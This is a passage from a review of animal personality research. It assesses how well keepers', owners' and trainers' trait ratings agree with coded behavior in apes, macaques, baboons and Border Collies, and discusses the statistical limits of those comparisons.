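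The evidence for that meaning is thin. Only 16 apes took the tests, the .42 is not significant at the usual .05 level, and the researchers split the situations after the general result had disappointed them. The result is still interesting because this was the only behavior in the study that the descriptions did not cover, and the adjective did better there. Uher and Asendorpf note that adjectives may predict a wider range of behavior than the study measured.

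### Do adjectives summarize remembered behavior?

Uher and Asendorpf also wanted to know how a keeper arrives at a judgment such as "dominant". She may recall particular acts, such as the ape taking food from others, and sum them up in the adjective. If so, measured behavior should be related to the adjective ratings only through the description ratings, a pattern psychologists call mediation.

The researchers first selected the 7 of 17 traits in which measured behavior was significantly correlated with both kinds of rating. They then used a regression to predict the adjective ratings from measured behavior and description ratings together, estimating how much each one contributes when the other is held constant. For dominance, measured behavior had a correlation of .61 with the adjective ratings. With the description ratings held constant, its contribution fell to −.10, while the description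 ratings contributed .97. Five other traits showed the same pattern. The exception was curiosity, where neither contribution was significant (.31 for measured behavior and .34 for description ratings).

Uher and Asendorpf infer that keepers formed their adjective judgments from how often they had seen specific, telling behaviors. Their results fit this account, but they also fit the opposite order. A keeper who has long thought of an ape as dominant may "remember" it taking food because that is what dominant apes do. If the calculation is reversed for dominance using the published correlations, measured behavior still contributes about .3 to the description ratings when the adjective ratings are held constant. This slightly favors Uher and Asendorpf's account, since the descriptions seem to hold some information about behavior that the adjective lacks. But descriptions written to match the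 tests would hold such information whichever judgment came first.

Another complication is that the keepers rated descriptions and adjectives in the same session, in one mixed list, so a keeper's mood or her liking for an ape could affect both. For persistence, the two ratings correlated .97, which suggests that the keepers were giving almost the same answer twice. Their ratings were also more stable than the apes' behavior. Between the first round and the second, about five weeks later, ratings on single items correlated .88 on average, while single behavior codes correlated .78. Keepers' impressions of an ape may change less than the ape does, or the keepers may have remembered some of their earlier answers. Uher and Asendorpf warn against judging how stable personality is from ratings alone.

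### How much 20 apes of four species can show

In a sample this small, a correlation had to exceed about .47 to be significant. Thirteen of the 17 correlations between measured behavior and description ratings were significant, as were seven of the 17 with adjective ratings. Chance alone would produce about one in each set. Uher and Asendorpf also decided in advance which behaviors belonged to which trait, while Carlstead and colleagues had correlated every rhinoceros trait with every behavior. The overall pattern is therefore not a result of selecting the significant correlations. The individual correlations are much less certain, because the margin of error around each is wide. The adjective correlations for persistence (.47) and sexual activity (.48) could easily have been nonsignificant with one ape more or fewer.

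Leaving out four apes appears to have lowered the correlation between the two kinds of curiosity rating. It was .68 across all 20 apes, but the mediation analysis could use only the 16 that took the tests, and its published figures imply a correlation of about .56 among them.

The researchers also pooled four species, which can create a correlation that doesn't exist within any one species. In an invented example, keepers rate two bonobos 4 and 5 for playfulness and two gorillas 1 and 2. The bonobos play for 10 and 8 minutes, and the gorillas for 4 and 2. Within each species, the ape with the higher rating plays less. Yet the correlation across all four animals is .80, because the bonobos score higher than the gorillas on both measures.

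Pooling the species could also lower a correlation. Four of the ten keepers rated only one species. If a gorilla keeper calls a gorilla playful because it plays a lot for a gorilla, her ratings leave out differences between species that the behavior codes include.

Friendliness to youngsters, the trait with the best agreement, is the most exposed to this problem. Almost 40 percent of the apes in the chimpanzee and orangutan groups were under seven years old, compared with 17 percent in the bonobo and gorilla groups. An ape surrounded by youngsters has more chances to be friendly to them, and both keepers and observers would notice. Uher and colleagues reduced the effect by recording only whether any youngster was near, not how many, but a mother with an infant would still score high on every method whatever her temperament.

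Testing for species effects requires separating the correlations within species from those between species averages. *Three Methodological Core Issues of Comparative Personality Research* (Uher, 2008) recommends a method for this, but it needs far more than five animals per species. Uher and colleagues found that the four species had similar average profiles across the 76 behavior codes, but this shows only that acts common in one species were mostly common in the others. The species could still differ greatly in particular traits.

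The comparison between adjectives and behavior descriptions was uneven in ways that a larger sample would not fix. Most traits had two descriptions but only one adjective, and an average of two answers is usually more reliable than a single answer. The descriptions were also narrower than the adjectives and resembled the behavioral tests. Uher and Asendorpf acknowledge that narrow questions tend to predict narrow behavior better. They argue that grammar matters too, because a 1991 study of people by Peter Borkenau and Müller found verbs more informative than adjectives even when both were equally broad. But breadth and grammar varied together in the ape study, so its results cannot separate their effects. A fairer comparison would test both kinds of rating against behavior that neither set of statements was written to match.

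### Deriving traits from a species' behavior

The descriptions resembled the tests because Uher had derived both from the same list of ape behavior. Most personality questionnaires, by contrast, start from words. Psychologists who study people have long assumed that everyday language has words for the differences that matter most in human social life, so a dictionary is a reasonable place to look for traits. Uher objects that people had no comparable reason to develop words for the differences between gorillas. Someone who starts with human adjectives may miss traits that gorillas have and humans lack.

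The choice of adjectives can also determine how many components a study finds. A list first developed for rhesus monkeys yielded three components in chimpanzees. A longer list, based on a human personality questionnaire, yielded six, including those three, because it covered traits that the shorter list left out.

*Comparative personality research* (Uher, 2008) and the studies based on it start from what a species does. The researcher reads the biological literature, preferably work not about personality, and lists the behaviors that most members of the species show and the situations they typically meet. The researcher then pairs each behavior with each situation. When a great ape meets an unfamiliar object, for example, noticing it quickly suggests vigilance, investigating it suggests curiosity, playing with it suggests playfulness, fleeing from it suggests anxiousness, and attacking it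 suggests aggressiveness. These candidates count as traits if individuals differ in them and the differences last.

For great apes, this produced 19 candidate traits. Two, competitiveness and self-care, were not rated because the researchers could measure them only later, from video. Some of the others, such as food orientation and sexual activity, have no clear place in the standard models of human personality. Measured food orientation correlated .69 with keepers' ratings on behavior descriptions and .54 with their ratings on the adjective "gluttonous". Measured sexual activity correlated .62 with the descriptions and .48 with the matching adjective. These correlations are Uher's best evidence, since a questionnaire built on human traits would probably not have asked about either trait.

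The method still relies on human judgment, because somebody has to decide that investigating a duck and eating a blue pear both belong to the human concept of "curiosity". Behaviors grouped under one label were sometimes not positively correlated. Uher and colleagues measured persistence by how long an ape kept pressing buttons that no longer released food and by how often it worked at puzzle boxes in its enclosure, and the two measures correlated −.30. They reply that low agreement between situations can hide stable individual patterns, much as Mischel had argued for people. Some apes were more aggressive to keepers than to masked strangers, while others were more aggressive to the strangers, and these differences mostly persisted when the apes were tested again. This is a good reason to study patterns, but also to doubt that an average of the two persistence measures describes a single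 trait.

The proposal drew several commentaries. In *Climbing out of our minds to understand personality* (2008), Wendy Johnson, a psychologist who studies the genetics of behavior, wrote that the method is difficult to implement but may be an important way to get beyond seeing animals in human terms. Alexander Weiss and Mark Adams, who use adjective questionnaires with primates, were less persuaded. According to Uher's published response, they argued that human trait lists are a fair place to start because closely related species are likely to share traits, and that researchers lose a common scale for comparing species if each has its own measures.

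On relatedness, Uher asks where to set the cutoff for closeness to humans. Orangutans are more closely related to humans than dogs are, but dogs have adapted to living with people, so a trait that dogs share with humans may have evolved separately. On the common scale, she answers that different procedures can serve the same function. Researchers test boldness by touching squid with an eyedropper, springing a plate up in front of birds and lifting crabs out of the water. Each is a mild threat suited to the species, and the time an animal takes to recover is a measure of its boldness. But researchers still can't say how many seconds of hiding in a crab equal one in a squid. Weiss and Adams' objection is therefore a strong one for comparisons between species, but it has little bearing on whether a keeper's adjective matches what one ape does compared with another of its species.

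Weiss (2017) later defended the questionnaires more fully in *A human model for primate personality*. He points out that ratings of chimpanzees in zoos, a sanctuary and a research center all yielded a similar set of six components, and that the raters' culture made little difference. Ratings of closely related species produce different components, which would be odd if raters were projecting one human pattern onto every animal. Weiss also cites studies of langurs, macaques and bonobos in which recorded behavior grouped into components much like those from ratings. He acknowledges an exception in bonobos, where the components found in zoos differ considerably from those found in the wild.

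These findings are good evidence that ratings as a whole reflect something about the animals. They do not validate an adjective that fails on its own, as the one for friendliness to conspecifics did in Leipzig, because a component combines many adjectives and can be valid even if a few of them are not. Uher became more critical of ratings. Uher and Visalberghi (2016), in *Observations versus assessments of personality*, compared five methods in several species and reported numerous biases in ratings. A more recent opinion article, *Which animals have personality*, recommends testing how well models of human personality fit a species while also looking for dimensions that only that species has.

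## Mixed results in macaques, baboons and chimpanzees

Outside Leipzig, researchers have compared ratings with behavior records within a single species, sometimes in the wild. The records usually had not been matched to the rating form in advance. Results range from good agreement to none.

### Rhesus macaques, years after the ratings

Capitanio (1999), in *Personality Dimensions in Adult Male Rhesus Macaques*, used ratings of adult males that lived in half-acre cages. The ratings formed four components: Sociability, Confidence, Excitability and Equability (roughly, an even temper). He correlated these components with the males' behavior in quite different situations, including in their birth groups, in small and sometimes unstable social groups, in pairs, in individual cages where researchers tested their reactions, and while watching videotapes. Some of the behavior was recorded four and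 a half years after the ratings.

Capitanio found the links that Gosling and Vazire cited, between Sociability and friendly contact and between Confidence and aggression. Capitanio also found that males rated high on Equability were less aggressive and more passive. Excitability was harder to interpret because males rated high on it were somewhat inconsistent in their social behavior. Capitanio suggested that these males overreacted to new circumstances and had too few chances to escape.

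The delay and the change of place make these results more convincing than a correlation measured in a single afternoon, because a male's passing mood would not carry over to another cage years later. The main doubt is that the records from the group where a male was born may partly measure the size of his family. Sociability was strongly related to the number of relatives he had in that group. Capitanio took this as a sign that early life shapes the trait, but a large family also gives a young male more monkeys to sit with.

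In *Confirmatory factor analysis of personality structure in adult male rhesus monkeys* (2005), two new observers recorded the behavior of 58 adult males and then rated them on 50 items. Their ratings grouped into the same four components as Capitanio's. This supports the grouping of the adjectives, but the ratings are poorly suited to comparison with the recorded behavior because the same two people produced both. *Temperament Predicts the Quality of Social Interactions in Captive Female Rhesus Macaques* (Pomerantz and Capitanio, 2021) extended the work on prediction to females, using traits measured in infancy.

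*Chimpanzee personality predicts behavior*, by Pederson, King and Landau (2005), reported that ratings of chimpanzees were associated with their observed behavior. Three years earlier, Gosling and Vazire had complained that few studies had tested for this association.

### Baboons and dyed eggs

Carter, Marshall and colleagues (2011), in *Evaluating animal personalities*, compared ratings with a field experiment on 58 wild chacma baboons in Namibia. Seven observers rated each baboon's boldness on a single scale from −2 (shy, retreats readily, can be fearful) to 2 (assured, not tentative). They had followed the baboons for three to six months, for at least 12 hours on about three days in five. They did not discuss their ratings, which agreed well (.80, where 1 is perfect agreement).

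In the experiment, the researchers waited until a baboon was traveling between food patches with no neighbor within 25 meters, then offered it a food it had never eaten, either a hard-boiled egg (sometimes peeled and dyed red or green) or a small bread roll of the same shape. From video, they coded how soon the baboon approached, touched and ate the food, and how long it inspected and handled it. None of the seven raters saw an experiment, so this is one of the better studies in the field at keeping ratings separate from recorded behavior.

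The five codes formed two components, engagement and approach. A baboon scored high on engagement if it spent a long time inspecting and handling the food and ate it soon, and high on approach if it reached and touched the food quickly. The boldness ratings correlated .56 with engagement but were not significantly related to approach. The link with engagement held when the researchers allowed for age, and troop, sex and type of food made no significant difference.

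The lack of a link between the ratings and approach is odd, because approach is what many people would expect "bold" to mean, and researchers often measure boldness by timing it. Carter and colleagues find it unsurprising because the calculation makes the two components independent of each other, but a rating that correlates .56 with one component could still correlate strongly with the other. The observers may have been judging how a baboon behaves once it is close to something strange. Or the ratings and the engagement score may both reflect something about feeding that has little to do with boldness.

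The match that encouraged Carter and colleagues, between their baboon figure and the .56 from the Leipzig apes, is probably a coincidence. The baboon figure concerns one trait and one of two components. The Leipzig figure is a mean over 17 traits for ratings of described acts, and the mean for adjectives was only .35.

Carter and colleagues also tested whether the two methods would give a baboon the same label, since some researchers sort animals into "bold" and "shy" groups. The observers tended to place baboons toward the bold end of their scale, while more baboons had engagement scores toward the shy end. With each method's usual cutoff, a baboon could be bold according to the observers and shy according to its engagement score. Agreement improved when the researchers applied the same cutoff to both methods, for example by calling the top half bold. A correlation avoids the problem because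 it uses the full range of scores, which Carter and colleagues recommend keeping.

### Matches between different traits

Other researchers have started with broad questionnaires and long lists of behaviors, then looked for links between the two. Ebenau, von Borell and colleagues (2019), in *Integrative personality assessment in wild Assamese macaques (Macaca assamensis)*, studied four groups in Thailand. Observers who knew the animals from a long-term project rated 107 of them on the Hominoid Personality Questionnaire, which many primate researchers use. It lists 54 adjectives, each with a short description of behavior. The researchers also coded the behavior of 24 adult males.

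The strongest reported link was between traits with different names. *Comparison of personality domains derived from personality ratings and behavioral observations* (Katayama, Nakamichi and Yamada, 2026) reports that males rated high on Activity also scored high on coded Sociability. The rated component included "playful", "active", "curious" and "lazy". The coded one included friendly behavior and the variety of a male's contacts, but no measure of how active he was. The observers may have had social activity in mind when they rated a male as active. This explanation resembles Uher and Asendorpf's conclusion about "excitable" and has the same weakness, since it was proposed after the correlation was found.

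There is also some reason to suspect chance. Four rated and four coded components make 16 possible pairs, and with 24 males a correlation must exceed about .40 to be significant. There is a fair chance that at least one of the 16 will be that large even if the ratings and coded behavior are unrelated. A strong correlation is less likely to be due to chance, but the explanation needs to be tested in other animals.

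Ebenau and colleagues looked for the best combined description of the males and arrived at two solutions. One combined four coded components with rated Confidence, and the other combined four rated components with coded Vigilance. Their coding apparently missed something that the observers saw as confidence, and the questionnaire did not cover how often a male looked around.

*Measuring personality in the field* (2018) compares trait ratings, everyday behavior and experiments in one population of wild Barbary macaques. Katayama and colleagues describe the agreement between its rated and coded components as partial.

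The bonobo results in *Bonobo personality traits are heritable and associated with vasopressin receptor gene 1a* (Staes, Weiss and colleagues, 2016) are also mixed, although the study recorded far more behavior. People familiar with the bonobos, mostly zookeepers, rated them on the same questionnaire. Staes and eight students watched the animals for about 32 hours each and filmed their reactions to model predators, blue pasta, durian fruit and puzzle feeders. Forty-four bonobos in European zoos had both questionnaire and behavior scores.

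Six rated and four coded components gave 24 correlations. Staes and colleagues describe the components as largely independent, with two clear exceptions. Rated Openness was positively correlated with coded Openness, which covers curiosity and exploration, and rated Conscientiousness was negatively correlated with coded Sociability, in which grooming is prominent. The researchers consider both links reasonable given what the components contain. No rated component, not even Extraversion, had a clear positive link with coded Sociability, which is harder to explain. Rated Openness was also positively correlated with coded Boldness, and the researchers suggest that the questionnaire does not distinguish animals that approach new objects from animals that approach threats.

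### Thirty-two Japanese macaques

Katayama and colleagues studied a free-ranging group of monkeys at a park in Kyoto, where staff feed them and records of family ties go back to 1954. They chose 27 adult females and 5 adult males, aged 13 to 31. Katayama watched each monkey for about 6.6 hours in 20-minute sessions over two years and recorded 20 behaviors.

In late 2015, researchers who had each known the group for at least two years rated the monkeys on a 55-item version of the Hominoid Personality Questionnaire, including one item that Katayama and colleagues had added. The main analysis used three raters and excluded Katayama's ratings, so none of its raters had collected the behavior codes. The raters were asked not to discuss the animals.

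The raters agreed almost perfectly about which monkeys were "dominant" (.94) and well about "sociable" (.73). They agreed much less about "friendly" (.43) and "curious" (.27), and hardly at all about "playful" (.02) or "anxious" (.00). The Kyoto monkeys averaged 21 years old, which is elderly for a macaque, so the raters may have seen little play.

The researchers dropped the less reliable items, and the remaining 25 formed three components. Dominance included "dominant" and "persistent", with "submissive" and "fearful" loading negatively. Anxiety included "excitable", "aggressive" and "irritable", with "gentle" loading negatively. Friendliness included "helpful", "friendly" and "affectionate", with "solitary" loading negatively.

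The behavior codes formed two components. Coded Sociability mostly reflected how much a monkey groomed, approached and stayed near its relatives. Coded Grooming reflected how many monkeys outside its family it groomed and how much it groomed them.

The researchers then used regression to predict each rated component from both coded components together with sex, rank, age and number of relatives. The table shows the results for every predictor except sex. Each figure is the expected change in the rating, in standard deviations, when that predictor rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same. The figures for rank are negative because 1 is the highest rank.

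| Predictor | Rated Dominance | Rated Anxiety | Rated Friendliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | −.78 (significant) | −.26 | −.60 (significant) |
| Age | .26 (significant) | −.34 | −.19 |
| Number of relatives | −.12 | −.23 | .33 |
| Coded Sociability | .26 | −.02 | .07 |
| Coded Grooming | .12 | .21 | .00 |

Neither coded component significantly predicted any rated one. Katayama and colleagues had expected the two methods to produce the same traits, but conclude that they did not. One explanation they offer is that their codes lacked context. For example, a monkey may groom another to make up after a fight, which is weak evidence that it is friendly. Another explanation is that some traits are easier for raters to see than others.

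### How much the null result rules out

Two of the three rated components, Dominance and Anxiety, should show in how often a monkey threatens, attacks or displaces others, but the final comparison included no such behavior. The researchers used only behaviors with a repeatability of at least .20 between the first and second observation periods, and then removed two more that fitted poorly with the rest.

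| Behavior code | Repeatability | In the final comparison? |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching relatives | .46 | Yes |
| Number of grooming partners outside the family | .32 | Yes |
| Grooming relatives | .23 | Yes |
| Being supplanted (moving away when another monkey approaches) | .23 | No, fitted poorly with the rest |
| Threats | .19 | No |
| Aggression | .00 | No |
| Supplanting others | .00 | No |

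The repeatability of .00 for aggression is weak evidence that the monkeys had no lasting differences in aggressiveness. Serious aggression is rare, and a few hours of watching, divided into two unequal periods, may catch only one or two incidents per monkey, so the margin of error runs from .00 to .32. As defined, the code also appears to combine attacks that a monkey made with attacks that it received, which would give an attacker and its victim similar scores.

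The third reason is that the researchers calculated repeatability after removing the effects of sex, rank, age and number of relatives. A high-ranking monkey supplants others largely because of its rank, so little lasting difference between monkeys may remain once rank is removed. Some monkeys may still have regularly supplanted others more often, but the .00 suggests that any such difference was mostly due to these four attributes.

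The comparison was fairer for Friendliness, because both coded components measure friendly behavior. The result for coded Grooming was .00 with a standard error of .16, so a strong link between being rated friendly and grooming many animals outside the family is unlikely.

The estimate for coded Sociability is much less certain, at .07 with a standard error of .28. That gives a 95 percent interval of about −.5 to .6. The interval printed in the paper is narrower and seems to be a 90 percent interval. The standard error is large because coded Sociability overlaps heavily with the other predictors. The reported overlap figure implies that they, including the number of relatives, account for about 74 percent of its variation. This component consists mostly of time spent with relatives, such as grooming them, which is impossible for a monkey that has none.

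Katayama and colleagues had good reason to adjust for relatives, since raters might call a monkey sociable just because it has a large family to sit with. But if growing up in a large family makes a monkey more sociable, as Capitanio suspected of his rhesus males, the adjustment also removes part of the trait. A sample of 32 monkeys is too small to tell which of these is happening, and so whether to adjust.

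### Rated dominance and rank

Rated Dominance did closely follow one record of behavior, rank. Whether this counts as convergence depends on how the researchers measured rank. For the females, they used 1,263 acts recorded between April 2013 and March 2014, including attacks, threats, supplanting and submissive signals. From the wins and losses in each pair, they calculated a David's score for each female, which gives more credit for beating an animal that often wins.

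So rank summarizes a year of recorded acts, many of the same kinds as those in the codes that the researchers dropped. But rank depends on who gives way to whom, while the codes counted how often a monkey was involved. A top-ranking female may seldom fight because the others move aside when she approaches. Rank also draws on far more than 6.6 hours of observation per animal. In this respect, the link between rated Dominance and rank is a success for the ratings.

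This is a weak success, however, because people who worked with the monkeys already knew their ranks. One low-ranking monkey had no recorded dominance acts, so staff and researchers placed her at the bottom from experience. The raters had spent at least two years with the group and had surely seen which monkeys gave way, and one item asked them directly how "dominant" each monkey was. They agreed almost perfectly on that item, as one would expect if they all knew the hierarchy. Gosling's hyena ratings had the same problem, though this study at least did not add the raters' scores to its measure of rank.

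Friendliness ratings also rose with rank. Katayama and colleagues think this may be because rated Dominance and rated Friendliness were correlated. It may also be because Japanese macaques usually groom monkeys that rank above them, so a high-ranking monkey with others gathered around it may look friendly without doing much to attract them.

Records from wild chimpanzees offer a better test of whether dominance ratings reflect anything beyond rank. Weiss, Feldblum and colleagues (2023), in *Personality traits, rank attainment, and siring success*, studied 34 males at Gombe National Park in Tanzania. In 2010, 18 Tanzanian field researchers, some with decades of experience, had rated the Gombe chimpanzees on a Swahili questionnaire. Weiss and colleagues calculated daily rank scores for each male from 1978 to 2015, using a method similar to the one used for chess ratings. They based the scores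 on 6,153 pant-grunts, calls that a chimpanzee gives only to one that ranks above it.

Males rated higher in Dominance and lower in Conscientiousness had higher ranks. (In chimpanzees, "Conscientiousness" means being predictable and not reckless or aggressive.) Weiss and colleagues point out that rated Dominance is broader than rank. It includes being decisive and fearless, and no item mentions pant-grunts or winning fights. But it does include the word "dominant", and people who follow chimpanzees every day know which ones pant-grunt to which, so the ratings may partly reflect what raters already know about rank.

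The results for paternity are stronger. Genetic data on 55 births showed that males rated higher on Dominance and lower on Conscientiousness had fathered more offspring, even when the analysis accounted for each male's rank at the time. Observers cannot easily identify fathers by watching, because female chimpanzees mate with several males. The raters may still have seen which males mated often, or heard about earlier paternity tests. Even so, the ratings seem to contain information about the males that their rank does not.

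Using "dominance" for both the rated trait and rank adds to the confusion between them. Neumann and colleagues, in *Personality of Wild Male Crested Macaques (Macaca nigra)*, note that biologists use the word for a relationship between two animals, which changes when one challenges the other or moves away. They suggest renaming the rated trait, and propose "Aggressiveness" for rhesus macaques. That name would suit the Kyoto monkeys less well, because their "aggressive" ratings fell mainly under Anxiety.

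### Chimpanzees 25 years apart

Murray and Diaz (2025), in *Long-term stability of chimpanzee personality*, compared trait ratings with coded behavior over about 25 years. In the first wave, people rated 59 zoo chimpanzees on a version of the Madingley Questionnaire, an older list of adjectives for primates. The ratings formed five components: Submissiveness, Extraversion, Neuroticism, Agreeableness and Openness. Behavior coded in that wave also formed five: Grooming, Play, Sociability, Aggression and Responsibility. In the second wave, the researchers coded the behavior of 19 chimpanzees and found three components: Popularity, Sociability and Influence. Only 11 chimpanzees took part in both waves.

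Murray and Diaz predicted that the early ratings would not correlate with the later codes, because the two methods measure different things, but that the early and late codes would correlate. The results largely supported both predictions, and the early and late codes agreed most closely for sociability.

The stability of the codes is notable because the records of behavior were made 25 years apart and, with only eleven animals, a correlation must exceed about .60 to be significant. Evidence from the wild makes this stability more believable. *Long-term repeatability in social behaviour suggests stable social phenotypes in wild chimpanzees* draws on observers' records spanning up to 19 years for some individuals. Several kinds of social behavior were repeatable after the researchers allowed for changes in the environment and the group, so chimpanzees that groom a lot evidently tend to keep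 doing so.

The failure to find a correlation between ratings and later codes is much weaker evidence. If the true correlation were .50, a test with a sample of 11 would fail to detect it about two times in three. Murray and Diaz predicted no correlation, so a study too small to detect one would appear to support their prediction even if it was false.

The early ratings and the late codes also differ in both time and method, whereas the two sets of codes differ only in time. A chimpanzee that its keepers described accurately in the first wave may have changed before the later coding. The codes for social behavior were stable, which makes a complete change unlikely, but the ratings covered other traits too. Comparing ratings and codes from the same wave, when many more chimpanzees took part, would test more directly whether the methods agree.

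A larger study of captive chimpanzees also found little agreement between the methods. For the dissertation *Scale development and construct validation of a chimpanzee rating scale*, 21 people who had worked with 143 chimpanzees at a Texas research center rated them on a new questionnaire. The raters agreed well enough on 40 of the 41 items, which formed six components, including Dominance and Openness. The researcher then predicted how these components would relate to measures that included the chimpanzees' reactions to a new stimulus, general behavior, injuries, illnesses and blood chemistry.

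The predicted links mostly did not appear. There was some evidence that the components were unrelated to things they should be unrelated to, but ratings that measured nothing would also pass that test. The missing links are a more serious problem for ratings than the results from the 11 chimpanzees, because a sample of 143 animals is large enough to detect even modest correlations. The questionnaire was new, though, so the result may not apply to older ones.

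### Inaccurate ratings or narrow codes

Researchers disagree about how to interpret such results. One possibility is that the ratings are inaccurate, perhaps because raters infer an animal's character from what they know of its rank, age, family and reputation. The Kyoto results fit this explanation fairly well, since rank and age predicted the ratings but the monkeys' grooming did not.

Murray and Diaz favor the other reading, that ratings capture more than the codes do. Their ratings covered intelligence, apprehension, excitability and gentleness, none of which the codes captured, and they consider the ratings a fuller description of each chimpanzee. Carter and colleagues similarly suggest that an observer draws on many situations and judges against a fixed description, while an experimental score only places an animal relative to others in one situation. Chotard and colleagues, in *Testing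 for personality consistency across naturally occurring behavioral contexts in sanctuary chimpanzees*, use the baboon experiment as an example of this limit, since it tested boldness only toward new food. They prefer to record everyday behavior, including play, feeding and vigilance, which is time-consuming but shows the circumstances in which each trait appears.

A low correlation between ratings and behavioral codes fits both interpretations equally well. But the ratings being "more comprehensive" cannot explain a mismatch on a trait that both methods are meant to measure. If keepers rate a chimpanzee as sociable and observers see it sit alone for 30 hours, the keepers' rating of its intelligence doesn't explain the discrepancy.

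The claim that ratings capture more can be tested against outcomes that the raters could not have known. The paternity results from Gombe come close to such a test. Weiss and colleagues also cite studies in which male chimpanzees rated higher on Agreeableness lived longer, and in which ratings of Dominance and Conscientiousness were related to the proportion of gray matter in one region of the brain, which keepers cannot see. These findings make it hard to believe that ratings consist only of reputation, but they don't establish that the adjectives are the right ones. A healthy chimpanzee may be more helpful and live longer, and raters who notice its good condition could score it as agreeable.

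In the bonobo study, Staes and colleagues estimated how much of the variation in each component was due to genetic differences. After allowing for zoo group, mother, age and sex, the estimates were 8 to 19 percent for the rated components and 6 to 13 percent for the coded ones, which they also adjusted for rank. Genetic differences therefore accounted for similar shares of the variation in ratings and codes, although the two sets of components were mostly unrelated to each other. One would expect this pattern if each method measured something real and different. However, the estimates are small, and the researchers had ratings for many more animals than they had codes for.

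Ratings of boldness in baboons, curiosity in bonobos, and sociability and confidence in rhesus macaques correlated with behavior that resembles the trait. Most of the failures to find such correlations come from very small samples or from comparisons of broad components with behavior codes that did not closely match them. The Texas dissertation and the Kyoto result for grooming outside the family are harder to explain this way, and they suggest that some ratings are poor guides to behavior.

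New ratings of the 11 chimpanzees that Murray and Diaz followed would help to decide between the two interpretations. If current keepers who have never met the original raters described the animals as people did 25 years ago, the original ratings would be unlikely to rest on stories that one team of keepers told each other. The keepers would have to rate the animals without seeing the old scores, and the researchers would need to check that earlier keepers had not told them about the animals' reputations.

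## Owner ratings and test behavior in dogs

Zookeepers usually rate animals in the same enclosures where researchers record the animals' behavior, but dog owners and researchers seldom see a dog in the same situations. An owner lives with one dog for years and knows how it behaves at the front door, on walks and in thunderstorms. A researcher usually sees the dog for less than an hour in an unfamiliar place, where a stranger gives it a series of small tasks. *Holding back the genes*, a review of research on dog behavior and genetics, considers this an advantage of owner questionnaires because owners can judge from many events at home, while a test may consist of a single trial in an artificial setting.

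At Leipzig each keeper rated several apes, so a keeper who was generous with the word "curious" was generous to all of them. An owner usually rates only one dog, so a difference between owners can look like a difference between dogs. For example, one owner might give a 5 to a dog that another would give a 3. Some questionnaires, such as the C-BARQ, reduce this problem by asking about particular kinds of behavior. The version used in *Comparison of Canine Behaviour Scored Using a Shelter Behaviour Assessment* has 102 questions, which owners answer on a scale from 0 to 4. For chasing or trainability, 0 means "never" and 4 means "always".

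### The Vienna Dog Personality Test

In *Personality traits in companion dogs*, Turcsán, Wallis and colleagues (2018) tested 217 pet Border Collies and collected behavior codes for them, along with trait ratings of the same dogs by their owners and a stranger. The dogs lived in or near Vienna and were six months to 15 years old. Because they were all one breed, breed differences could not create a correlation, whereas species differences could have done so at Leipzig. Studying one breed may also have lowered the correlations, because Border Collies probably differ less from each other than dogs in general.

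The VIDOPET test has 15 parts and takes up to an hour. An unfamiliar experimenter greets the dog and later walks slowly toward it while staring into its eyes. The dog spends a minute alone in the room. The experimenter swings a piece of sausage on a string just out of the dog's reach, then puts another piece in a wire cage, and the dog can pull it out by a strap. The owner dresses the dog in a T-shirt and calls it while the experimenter rustles in a box of newspaper. A battery-operated toy dog rolls across the floor making a noise like human laughter.

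Coders scored the dogs' behavior from video, starting with 160 measures. They dropped those that were redundant, that hardly varied between dogs, or that two coders could not score consistently, and kept 70. Most of these formed five components.

| Coded component | Behavior that raised a dog's score |
|---|---|
| Sociability-obedience | Greeting the experimenter warmly, obeying quickly, playing ball |
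| Activity-independence | Exploring and moving about without following the owner |
| Problem orientation | Attending to the cage and a lidded bin, and getting the sausage out quickly |
| Novelty seeking | Interest in new objects and distractions |
| Frustration tolerance | Little snapping or whining when the sausage was out of reach |

A dog trainer, Sandra Scherner, watched the videos of 101 of the dogs without knowing their codes and rated them on 76 items such as "active" and "frustrated", each tied to one part of the test. She had chosen the items using other videos, together with Stefanie Riemer, who also coded some of the dogs. Scherner had no other role in the study. Nobody else rated the videos, so the study cannot show how closely a second trainer would have agreed with her.

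At the test, the owners of 207 dogs filled in a questionnaire of 45 statements, such as "Dog is curious". Before calculating any correlations, the researchers predicted which would be positive or negative. Bold figures in the table are correlations for the pairs where they predicted a link.

| Trait rating | Sociability-obedience | Activity-independence | Problem orientation | Novelty seeking | Frustration tolerance |
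|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainer: Sociability-activity | **.64** | **.50** | −.14 | .33 | −.30 |
| Trainer: Calmness | **.23** | **.33** | −.04 | −.03 | **.29** |
| Trainer: Excitability | .07 | **.42** | −.24 | **.35** | **−.48** |
| Trainer: Placid disposition | .07 | **−.02** | **−.59** | **.39** | **.01** |
| Trainer: Distractibility | −.18 | .05 | −.13 | −.15 | .10 |
| Owner: Fearfulness | **−.18** | −.03 | −.14 | −.04 | .13 |
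| Owner: Aggression towards people | **−.22** | −.06 | −.05 | .01 | .04 |
| Owner: Activity/excitability | **.22** | **.19** | −.06 | **.23** | −.23 |
| Owner: Responsiveness to training | .05 | −.10 | .07 | **−.26** | .08 |
| Owner: Aggression towards animals | −.13 | −.04 | .19 | −.12 | .11 |

Ten of the twelve correlations predicted for the trainer's ratings were significant and in the predicted direction. Their absolute values ranged from .23 to .64, with only one above .60, and averaged .42. Five of the six correlations predicted for the owners' ratings were also significant, but they lay between .18 and .23, and the sixth was in the opposite direction to the prediction. The two sets of ratings have the same success rate (83 percent) despite this difference in strength, because with about 200 dogs even a correlation of .14 is significant. By Rosenthal and Rubin's rule, correlations of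 .42 and .20 correspond to about 71 and 60 correct guesses in a hundred.

The reversed link probably doesn't come from owners misjudging their dogs. Turcsán and colleagues had expected novelty seekers to be easier to train, because such dogs might respond more to rewards. Afterwards they suggested that these dogs get distracted, so their owners find them less obedient. The coded component supports this explanation, because one of the measures that contribute most to Novelty seeking is how long a dog took to come when called while the experimenter rustled in her box. A dog could therefore score high partly by ignoring its owner. But owners' ratings of responsiveness to training were also unrelated to Sociability-obedience (.05), which includes how quickly dogs obeyed commands.

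The test produced little behavior to compare with three of the five traits that owners rated. It was designed to be mild, and no dog growled or barked at the experimenter when she came to greet it. The coding yielded no component for fear or aggression, so the researchers could check these ratings only against friendliness. They also didn't test the dogs with other dogs or with prey. The correlation of .19 between owner-rated Activity/excitability and coded Activity-independence is harder to explain, since both are supposed to measure how active a dog is. It may be low because dogs score higher on the coded component when they leave their owner's side in a strange room, which an energetic dog may not do.

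### Why a shared recording raises agreement

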